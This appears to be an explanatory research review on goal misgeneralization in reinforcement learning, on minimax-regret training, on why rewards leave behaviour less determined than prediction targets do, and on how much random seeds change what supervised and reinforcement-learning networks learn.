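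The method relies on regret, which is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible return. For a policy π on a level θ, it is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy with the smallest regret in the worst case, when an adversary picks whatever mix of levels gives that policy the most regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there. The adversary will therefore choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to it.

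Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings a policy's worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible value, the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels, including levels that were rare in training. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything that matters about the level, so a perfect policy would have zero regret on every level. If something is hidden, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

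Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler method of letting the adversary choose the levels with the lowest return, but it failed because the lowest returns come from mazes that no policy can solve. In the corner maze, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the levels that the adversary collected, compared with 18% of ordinary levels, and the agents didn't even learn to solve ordinary mazes. Unsolvable mazes have no regret, since even the best policy earns nothing in them.

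In practice, the adversary is a program that keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret, and the agent trains on levels from this collection. One version, PLR⊥, can keep only levels that the ordinary generator has produced, while another, ACCEL, also adds edited copies. In the main experiments, an edit could, for example, move a wall or the mouse, but could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the proxy from the intended objective.

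Both versions need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. The researchers tried calculating it exactly, which is possible only because these mazes are simple. They also tried a more practical estimate, the highest return the agent had achieved on that level.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals, about a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed, and some succeeded with less. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three mazes at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. When ACCEL's edits could also move the cheese, its agents went to the cheese even if the original levels never separated the goals. In the dish maze, when levels that separated the goals were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent misgeneralization than 200 million steps of most regret-based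 methods.

The practical estimate of regret failed in the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The levels that distinguish the goals have many keys and few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by chance. Because the highest return it has achieved is far below the maximum possible, the estimated regret is too low, and the adversary skips the levels the agent most needs to train on.

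The method also needs a level generator or editor that can produce revealing levels, and a reward that is correct on them. Even in the corner maze, some trained agents had blind spots, positions where they failed to collect the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped these for only one of the eight seeds, so it is unclear whether the other seeds share them.

If training came close to the ideal, agents from different seeds would all earn nearly the best possible return on every level the generator can build. They could still take different routes, but none could give up much reward to pursue a proxy goal. This isn't guaranteed on levels the generator can't build. If every maze it can build has one piece of cheese, agents from different seeds might make different choices in a maze with two.

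## Why might a reward determine behaviour less than a prediction target does?

A reward ranks actions but, unlike a prediction target, doesn't set how often each should be chosen when several tie for best. Two other arguments that rewards leave more behaviour open are that the agent collects its own data and that the reward for an episode carries very little information. There are good replies to all three arguments. For example, discounting breaks many ties, and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy gives training a single optimum again. The choice between going to the cheese and going to the corner is also a different kind of tie, which a prediction target can leave just as open.

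### Two equal pieces of cheese

Put the mouse at a fork, with a piece of cheese at the same distance on each side. It turns left with probability p. If the left piece is worth r_L and the right piece r_R, the expected reward is

p × r_L + (1 − p) × r_R.

The expected reward is linear in p, the probability of going left. If the left piece is worth more, the expected reward rises with p, so the best policy is to go left every time. If both pieces are worth the same, the expected reward doesn't depend on p, so every value of p is optimal.

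Now give a network a prediction task at the same fork. The data are 100 recorded turns by other mice, 70 of them to the left, and p is the probability the network gives to "left". Supervised learning usually scores such predictions by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. Language models are scored in the same way on each next word during pretraining. The average loss here is

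−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which has a single lowest point, at p = 0.7.

| Probability of "left" | Expected reward, both pieces worth 1 | Log loss on the 70/30 data (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | infinite |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes supervised training as bringing a model's distribution as close as possible to the data's. Plain reward maximization has no distribution to match, so if one output earns the highest reward, the optimal policy produces it every time.

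Where one action is strictly best, the reward determines behaviour completely. Where several actions tie for best, it doesn't, and ties are common when the reward only records success or failure. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a language model that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always repeats one correct answer earns as much as a model that varies its correct answers, and so does every mixture of the two, so infinitely many policies are optimal.

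### What training does with a tie

Suppose the network's output at the fork is a single number z, and the softmax function turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). After each turn, a policy-gradient algorithm compares the reward with a baseline b, its estimate of the average reward, and multiplies the difference by a learning rate η. A left turn changes z by η(r_L − b)(1 − p), and a right turn changes it by −η(r_R − b)p. Weighting each change by how often it happens gives the expected update:

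p × η(r_L − b)(1 − p) − (1 − p) × η(r_R − b)p = ηp(1 − p)(r_L − r_R).

The baseline cancels out. When the two rewards are equal, the expected update is zero for every p, so on average training doesn't push the mouse in either direction.

If the baseline exactly equals the common reward, every update is zero, and the mouse keeps whatever preference its initial weights gave it. If the baseline is off by c, z follows a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of η|c|√(p(1 − p)). With η|c| = 0.1 and an even start, that is 0.05 per step, so after 400 steps z will typically be about 1 away from zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 or 0.27. Two mice with different seeds could easily end up with opposite preferences. Averaging each update over a large batch slows the walk but doesn't give it a direction.

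Log loss does pull the network toward a particular prediction. For the 70/30 data, the average update is η(0.7 − p), which is positive when p is below 0.7 and negative when p is above it. Noise can still move the network away from 0.7, but the next updates push it back.

Adding a worse option changes the result for rewards. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how the probabilities p_i and p_j of two outcomes change in training without sampling noise:

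d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j,

where a_i and a_j are the advantages. If the mouse can only choose between two equal pieces of cheese, both advantages are zero and nothing moves. But suppose it turns left 50% of the time and right 30%, and goes straight on into an empty dead end 20% of the time. Left and right now both have an advantage of 0.2 over the average, and the equation gives 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04. The more common of the two equal actions pulls ahead, because the mouse tries it more often and so reinforces it more often. By the time the dead end's probability has fallen to 1%, left has about 78% and right about 21%.

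Small differences in the initial weights can therefore grow even though the rewards are equal. They grow slowly in this example because the advantage of both good actions shrinks as the mouse stops visiting the dead end. Sinha and colleagues' general claim that the ratio grows exponentially doesn't hold here.

They also trained an agent on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each attempt with others from the same batch. The agent ended up in one of the four regions most of the time. When they divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome, the agent visited all four. With this change, the theoretical optimum gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. Learning from rewards can therefore have a definite target distribution, but the designer has to build it in.

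### Ties that discounting breaks

Exact ties may be rare in practice. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, a piece of cheese worth 10 is worth 9.04 after ten steps and 8.86 after twelve, so the shorter route is strictly better. A penalty for each step has the same effect, as does a reward that depends directly on path length, like the one in a maze task in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

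Some ties remain even with a discount or a step cost. In an open grid, a mouse that has to go five squares right and five squares up has 252 shortest routes, all with the same discounted return. The nine equal levers in the cooperative game also remain tied.

A very small difference may also be too weak to matter within one run. In the fork example, the expected update after n turns is nηp(1 − p)δ, where δ is the difference between the two rewards, while the noise is about √n × η|c|√(p(1 − p)). The two are equal when

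n = c² / (p(1 − p)δ²).

If δ is 1% of c and the mouse starts at p = 0.5, this takes 40,000 turns. Until then, chance influences which way the mouse prefers to turn more than the reward does.

### A penalty that restores a single optimum

Designers can also change the objective so that only one policy is optimal. They choose a reference policy π₀ and subtract a penalty for departing from it, so that training maximizes

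expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over outputs sampled from the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Language-model training often uses the base model as π₀.

At the fork, let p₀ be the reference policy's probability of turning left. At the optimum, a small change in p must leave the objective unchanged, so

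r_L − r_R − β × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))] = 0.

Solving for the odds of turning left gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^((r_L − r_R)/β).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1. A reference that turns left 70% of the time therefore stays at 70%. For any number of outputs, the optimum is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that two outputs with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at any β above zero. Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes's rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. On this reading, training with the penalty matches a distribution, as supervised training does.

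*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s, well before it was used with language models. It also covers the entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting randomly, which is equivalent to a penalty with a uniform reference. With this bonus, the optimal mouse goes to each of two equal pieces of cheese half the time, whatever its seed.

This is a strong reply to the argument from ties, but one limit is that small differences in reward can overwhelm the reference. If the left piece is worth 0.1 more and β is 0.1, the share of left turns rises from 70% to 86%. If β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues say is a common setting, the same difference multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³, and the single optimal policy practically always goes left. If the difference of 0.1 came from an accidental quirk in the reward, that quirk would determine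 the policy's behaviour almost completely.

Another is that the network may be unable to represent the optimum exactly, which Dymetman expects to be the normal case. With success-or-failure rewards, the optimum approaches the "filtered model" as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. In Dymetman's example, the reference gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. If the network can't represent that distribution, training can only produce an imperfect one. One candidate is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time. With these numbers, the second scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064. A weak penalty can therefore favour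 a policy that rarely gives two of the three correct answers.

Entropy bonuses can also fail to keep outcomes varied. Sinha and colleagues used one in their grid experiment, and the GRPO agent still concentrated on one region. Such a bonus rewards random steps, and a mouse can wander randomly and still end up at the same piece of cheese every time. According to Dymetman, some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty entirely. Without it, the objective is again flat across answers with equal reward.

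### An agent that collects its own data

A mouse that never turns right gets no evidence about what is there. If it has a 1% chance of turning right in each episode, it has a 37% chance of never turning right in 100 episodes. If the larger piece of cheese is on the right, more than a third of such mice couldn't find out in that time, while the others could start to change their policy.

A network that learns from the 100 recorded turns doesn't have this problem, because its data includes the 30 right turns whatever it currently predicts. If it gives them too little probability, the correction is large. The mouse, by contrast, learns less about turning right the less often it does so.

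Early luck can therefore decide which action an agent learns to prefer, even when one action has the highest reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows this on a task with three actions, each with a fixed reward, using a variant of the policy gradient. With a low baseline, almost every action looked better than expected, so the agent reinforced whatever it tried. It soon chose the same action almost every time, and sometimes that action wasn't the best. With a high baseline, the agent tended to move away from the actions it had just tried.

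The ordinary softmax policy gradient settles on one action more slowly. According to *Small steps no more* (2025), even if an agent with a constant learning rate kept trying one action forever, the probability of the others would shrink no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so the agent keeps trying at least one other action from time to time. This gives little protection in a run of ordinary length, because at a rate of exactly 1/t an agent would try another action only about seven times between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

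Experience can also affect how well an agent learns later. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses experience stored in a replay buffer. In one condition, they updated the network 100,000 times on only the first 100 steps of experience before training normally. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps.

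In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that had failed because it updated its network too often, and gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh weights. The new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible return, so the data had been good enough, but the old network had lost the ability to learn from it. A 2024 survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that researchers have since moved from explaining this loss by early overfitting to more measurable causes, such as neurons that stop responding and weights that grow too large.

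As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds per task, resets raised SAC's average score over the middle half of results from 501 to 656. They often reduced the variation between runs too, which suggests that lasting effects of early training had caused some of that variation.

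Both experiments measured return, so neither shows that early experience changes an agent's goal. The tested algorithms also all reuse old experience, unlike PPO. Loss of the ability to learn isn't specific to rewards, since the earliest work on the effect used supervised networks whose data changed during training. Only the simpler part of the argument, that an agent's choices determine which evidence it gets, depends on reward.

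### Less than one bit per episode

The reward for an episode that can only succeed or fail carries at most 1 bit of information. If the agent succeeds with probability q, the average is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A pass-or-fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per episode when q, the chance of passing, is 50%, and about 0.08 bits when q is 1%. Pretraining text provides information with every token, the word or part of a word that the model has to predict. *LoRA Without Regret*, written by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines in 2025, puts this at around 1 bit per token. If an episode is thousands of tokens long, a model trained on a final reward absorbs roughly a thousandth as much information per token as it would in pretraining.

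A reward affects a policy-gradient update only through the advantage, which multiplies a direction that depends on the agent's actions and current weights. Thinking Machines conclude that an update can't contain more information about an unknown reward function than the advantage does. If the agent never succeeds, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing.

They tested this implication with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In one mathematics experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. Training the smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million weights, worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's weights. This result fits the information argument, but it would also occur if the task needed only a simple adjustment to what the model could already do.

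In an exchange collected in *sft v rl* (2025), Rishabh Agarwal argued that a rare success should count for more than a common one. A single success with a 1% chance does carry 6.6 bits, but the average of 0.08 bits per episode already includes it, because the other 99 episodes in every 100 carry almost nothing. Susan Zhang replied that the limit on information per episode comes from giving one reward at the end, and that rewards for intermediate steps would raise it. Thinking Machines itself says that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since an agent that also learns to predict its observations could get much more information from each episode.

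Another reply is that a few bits may be enough if they are relevant. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that most of the information in a text has little to do with succeeding at a particular task, while a reward concerns only that success. The same applies to goals, since a single bit from one maze with the cheese away from the corner can reveal whether going to the corner is rewarded.

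The number of bits matters more for explaining where the rest of the policy comes from. Whatever the reward doesn't determine comes from the starting point and chance. For an agent that starts with random weights, the seed sets the starting point. Language models trained from the same base model share a starting point, so if the reward provides little information, there is reason to expect their runs to stay similar. The 2026 essay argues along these lines that reinforcement learning can move a language model's weights only a short way. It gives no measurements, and it warns that a small change in a large model's weights can produce a large change in behaviour.

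### What a single optimum leaves open

Even an objective with a single optimum doesn't determine the network's weights. In a layer of 64 units, swapping two units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged, so at least 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, arrangements of the weights give identical behaviour. More importantly, the objective doesn't determine behaviour in situations that training didn't cover. A network that has learned to predict 70% at one fork can predict anything at a kind of fork it has never seen, with the same training loss.

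The same is true in the corner mazes. Suppose a network learns by supervised training to predict each step of a skilled mouse whose cheese is always in the upper right corner. The best prediction is unique in every training maze, but "towards the cheese" and "towards the corner" both give it, so the log loss can't distinguish the two rules. The small language models that learned different grammatical rules from the same sentences were also in this situation, though they were trained entirely by prediction.

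Adding a discount, an entropy bonus or a KL penalty to the reward doesn't determine which goal the agent learns either. A policy that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner take the same steps in every training maze, so they earn the same discounted return, have the same entropy and lie at the same distance from any reference policy. These additions can break ties between policies that act differently in training, but these two differ only in other mazes.

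A prediction target may still allow fewer goals in practice if its data cover more situations. The 2026 essay attributes much of the apparent generalization of pretrained models to the variety of small tasks involved in predicting ordinary text. If so, the advantage comes from the data rather than from log loss. Researchers would have to train two groups of learners on the same mazes, one with rewards and the other with recorded paths, to isolate the effect of the objective. They could then compare how often the seed changes where the learners in each group go when the cheese moves.

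## How much do supervised networks vary from seed to seed?

Supervised networks that differ only in their seed usually score almost the same on ordinary test data, but they can give very different answers on data unlike their training data. They differ more when the training data does less to determine the right answer. It is still unknown whether the seed matters less in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning. No known study trains the same network on the same task in both ways and compares both what the runs learned and how they scored.

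An image classifier doesn't pursue anything, so its nearest equivalent to a mouse's learned goal is the rule it uses to reach its answers. Like a goal, that rule may become apparent only when the situation changes.

### Image classifiers on damaged photographs

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much larger collection of images. The BiT copies shared their pretrained weights but differed in the fine-tuning seed and in how the researchers initialized the new weights. The researchers then stress-tested both groups on damaged versions of the ordinary test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

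| Test photographs | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation), % | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation), % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. The test has 50,000 photographs, so chance in choosing them explains less than 0.2 points of the 2.4-point spread. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. But the seed mattered much less for some kinds of damage, and accuracy barely differed between runs when the brightness was changed.

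Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Part of this increase is due to low accuracy, because networks that are usually wrong can give many different wrong labels. The figures were lower for BiT, a larger network trained on more data, at 25% and 9%, but disagreement was still higher on ObjectNet.

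D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between training and use. Their example of a mismatch is a skin-cancer classifier trained on photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions. The marks carry real information about the diagnosis, so every accurate network should learn to use them, whatever its seed. This is the supervised counterpart of a goal that is wrong but predictable. With pixelated photographs, by contrast, several solutions did about equally well on the ordinary data, and the seed helped determine which one a run learned.

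### Fine-tuning the same language model many times

Fine-tuning means training a network further on examples of one task after it has learned from a large body of data. Much of the early work on seeds used BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the initial weights of a small added output layer and the order of the examples changed.

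On the standard test, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of answers on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic test for networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. By this rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with subject and object swapped like this, the runs scored from 0% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%.

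Random answers would be unlikely to score 0%, so the lowest runs were applying the wrong rule. But even the best run was well short of mastering the right one, so the seed affected how strongly a run relied on the shortcut more than whether it learned the right rule. The variation was mostly confined to one of the test's six main categories, the one that includes the swaps, where scores ranged from 5% to 55%. Runs were reasonably consistent in the other five.

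Later work compared the weights of these 100 networks. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that the runs that used sentence structure and the runs that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. More training on the same examples would therefore probably not have merged the two groups.

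D'Amour and colleagues extended this kind of experiment to the pretraining seed. They pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. In one task, the networks rated how similar two sentences are, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. To test for gender stereotypes, the researchers checked whether the networks rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these differences in ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

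Their statistics allow a rough division of the variance between the two stages. Let σ_p² be the variance due to the pretraining seed and σ_f² the variance between fine-tuning runs of the same copy. With 20 runs per copy, the F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, should be about

F ≈ 1 + 20 × σ_p² / σ_f².

Judging by the F statistics, the pretraining seed accounts for about 30% of the variance in gender correlation in the similarity task (F = 9.66) and 26% in the pronoun task (F = 7.91). It accounts for about 71% of the variance in pronoun-task accuracy (F = 48.98). Five pretraining runs are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but the pretraining seed clearly still mattered after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning seed mattered too.

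Some of the apparent variation between fine-tuning runs is noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this noise from real differences between runs, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase recognition task. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was 0.21, so real differences made up about 7% of the observed variance. For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, and real differences made up about 86%. Fine-tuning can therefore be much less stable for one model than for another in the same family.

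### A newer fine-tuning result

Those studies are dated, since BERT is tiny by current standards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration with three different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe they had measured. They describe it as about twice the sampling error from testing only 1,000 questions, which they put at ±3.4 points.

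The comparison is loose. It sets the range of three runs against a margin of error, and the standard deviation between runs is uncertain (4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7). Nearly all the spread came from one poor run, which failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Its logic score also fell by about 20 points. The experiment shows that a single fine-tuning run can be misleading, but not how often this happens.

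All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning had a typical length of 132 to 152 words. The model's most visible habit was therefore stable even though its score varied, whereas McCoy and colleagues' networks had stable scores but learned different rules. This is probably because the training examples showed the model which language to reason in, while McCoy and colleagues' examples rarely distinguished the word-overlap rule from the correct one.

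*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports another case in which the training data determined the outcome. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on text meant to strengthen or weaken its preference for one of two ways of phrasing a sentence. The seed slightly changed the size of the effect but never its direction. Across five seeds, the text meant to strengthen the preference raised the study's measure of it by 0.66 to 0.84, and the text meant to weaken it lowered the measure by 0.38 to 0.49.

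### Pretraining from scratch

The seed affects more in pretraining, because the whole network starts from random weights. Pretraining also uses far more data. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. They then trained five small classifiers on top of each copy to resolve pronouns, leaving the copy unchanged. Accuracy on sentences about 60 occupations was 62.6% ± 1.2, but the correlation between the classifiers' gender associations and real employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed.

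Some of that range comes from training the classifiers, though Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part to pretraining. The sample is also small. With 60 occupations, the average correlation of 0.42 has a standard error of about 0.11, so a different list of occupations could have changed the ranking of the seeds. When the researchers continued pretraining on data more relevant to this correlation, text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she", the average fell to 0.26 and the range across seeds narrowed to between 0.0 and 0.4.

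The language models now in general use predict the next word, unlike BERT, which fills in gaps. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of next-word predictors, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size, and the networks learned linguistic information at similar stages of training. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

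Two of the 50 runs were outliers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14% for the true rate. Both were among the ten largest models, but two outliers would land in the same size group 18% of the time by chance, so this is only weak evidence that larger models go wrong more often. In both runs, the training loss jumped suddenly, and their accuracy was worse afterwards. These runs are more like the simulated bodies that never learned to walk than like the maze agent with an unusual object preference.

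Runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If four answers are equally popular, two runs at that level agree on 62.5% of the questions. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, but the researchers attribute this to the tests' poor reliability rather than real differences in bias, a problem that may also affect the BERT results.

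If log loss has a single lowest point, perfectly trained language models would all make the same predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested how close real models come to this. They took five seeds at each size from the same 50 runs and measured the KL divergence between the runs' next-token predictions. At first the models grew more alike, as they all learned how common each token is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000 they grew sharply less alike, as they began to use context. The loss fell throughout, so the models' predictions diverged during this period even though they fit the data better.

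After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, and the smallest hardly did. Runs agreed most in their predictions of frequent words and of function words such as "the". For rare words, the runs ended up less alike than before training. Untrained models agree because they all give every token about the same probability. The single optimum of log loss evidently makes runs more alike where there is plenty of data and the model is large enough to fit it. Elsewhere, the seed can still affect what a model predicts.

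How much larger models vary from seed to seed depends on what is measured. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) covers eight runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens each. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights changed, but performance on one common-sense test and the loss on Wikipedia text were fairly stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 over a set of tasks, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *PolyPythias* mentions an earlier set of ten pretraining runs with 7 billion parameters, but nobody has released those models.

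That last study concerns models that first train on an artificial language and then on ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated identical set-ups three times across several languages. In some set-ups, the first stage sped up learning in one run and slowed it down in another.

Varying either the initial weights or the data order alone produced nearly as much spread in the loss as varying both. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources acted independently, their variances should add, giving a standard deviation of 0.0105. The observed 0.0082 is lower, which is consistent with a cascade but could also be chance, since each figure comes from five models and could easily be off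 by a third. A cascade of this kind wouldn't need an agent that collects its own data, so it can't by itself make reinforcement learning a special case.

### Imitation and reward on the same task

Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning in which a model learns to copy recorded actions. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) comes closest to a matched comparison with reinforcement learning. It used both methods on the same tasks with a real robot arm, though the reinforcement learning was offline, meaning it learned from data collected beforehand.

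The researchers retrained 28 of these agents to give three seeds for each set-up they checked. About 90% of the retrained agents' scores changed by less than 2%, and the largest change was 6%. This suggests that reward-based learning can be quite stable when the agent doesn't collect its own data. But the researchers mostly retrained agents that had already done well, the best and second-best for each task. They also reported the changes for both methods together, tested each agent on only 12 attempts, and measured only scores, not how the agents would behave in a changed situation.

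Agents trained by imitation can also vary from run to run. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes agents that learned from recordings of people playing the game. The researchers were surprised that results varied between runs, because they had expected little variation in an ordinary classification problem. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), several kinds of network learned to control a low-cost robot arm from the same demonstrations. With one, ACT, differences between seeds were about as large as chance in the tests would produce. With another, SmolVLA, some seeds produced an arm that often failed to start moving. Both networks had the same learning signal, so the choice of network can change how much the seed matters.

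*Training spiking neuronal networks to perform motor control* compared two training methods with the same reward, using networks modelled on biological neurons to play a simple game. Performance varied with the seed when the networks learned from rewards during play, but hardly at all when an evolutionary algorithm selected the best networks. However, the evolved networks played almost perfectly, so their scores had little room to vary.

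Comparing the internal representations of networks hasn't filled the gap. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* found that networks trained by reinforcement learning on a task first given to monkeys sometimes reached the same performance with different strategies and internal representations. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found that three language models with different seeds had very similar patterns of resemblance between their layers. These results don't establish that prediction makes networks more alike inside, because the networks, tasks and measures were all different. Two models can also have the same pattern of resemblance between layers and still store different information in them.

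### Why a bias score and a maze preference have no common scale

We can't say whether the seed made more difference to the gender correlations of the 25 BERT models or to the maze agents' preferences.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference, so agents at 20% and 80% make opposite choices in most mazes. A correlation doesn't measure the size of a preference. Suppose one network is a single percentage point more likely to link "she" with a nurse than with a mechanic, and another is 50 points more likely. Both have a correlation of 1 if their preferences rise linearly with the employment statistics across all occupations. The range from 0.1 to 0.7 could therefore reflect large or very small differences in the networks' answers.

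Rescaling doesn't solve the problem. Dividing each result by its own standard deviation across seeds would make every spread equal to 1, and dividing by the widest possible range would only compare the two scales. The spread also depends on the choice of test, as it did with the red and green lines in the maze and with the HANS categories for BERT. Comparing the most variable test from each field would mostly measure how hard researchers had looked for variable tests.

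Seed-to-seed variation in supervised and reinforcement learning can be compared by measuring how often two runs make different choices in identical test situations. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of learner face the same situations, since even one group of ResNet-50 networks disagreed twice as often on ObjectNet as on ordinary photographs. It would therefore require simulated mice trained on the same mazes, some with rewards and others on recorded paths.

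Such an experiment would need more runs than most studies of seeds have used. With n runs per method, the logarithm of an estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)). Detecting that one method's standard deviation is R times the other's, in 80% of experiments, then takes about

n = 1 + (2.80 / ln R)²

runs of each. That is 18 runs if one spread is twice the other, and 49 if it is one and a half times as large. (The formula assumes a bell curve, so preferences that split into two camps would need a different test.) In the small maze, training 49 agents with rewards would take about 33 GPU-hours. The imitating mice would need a similar number of runs.

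## Does the seed still matter when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model?

The seed still matters, but it usually seems to matter less than the base model and the training data. Runs that start from the same model tend to change many of the same weights. In a test of political opinions, changing the seed typically shifted the results by a few percentage points. Chance can matter much more when the base model rarely uses the best strategy. In one toy world where this was the case, some runs learned that strategy completely and others didn't learn it at all.

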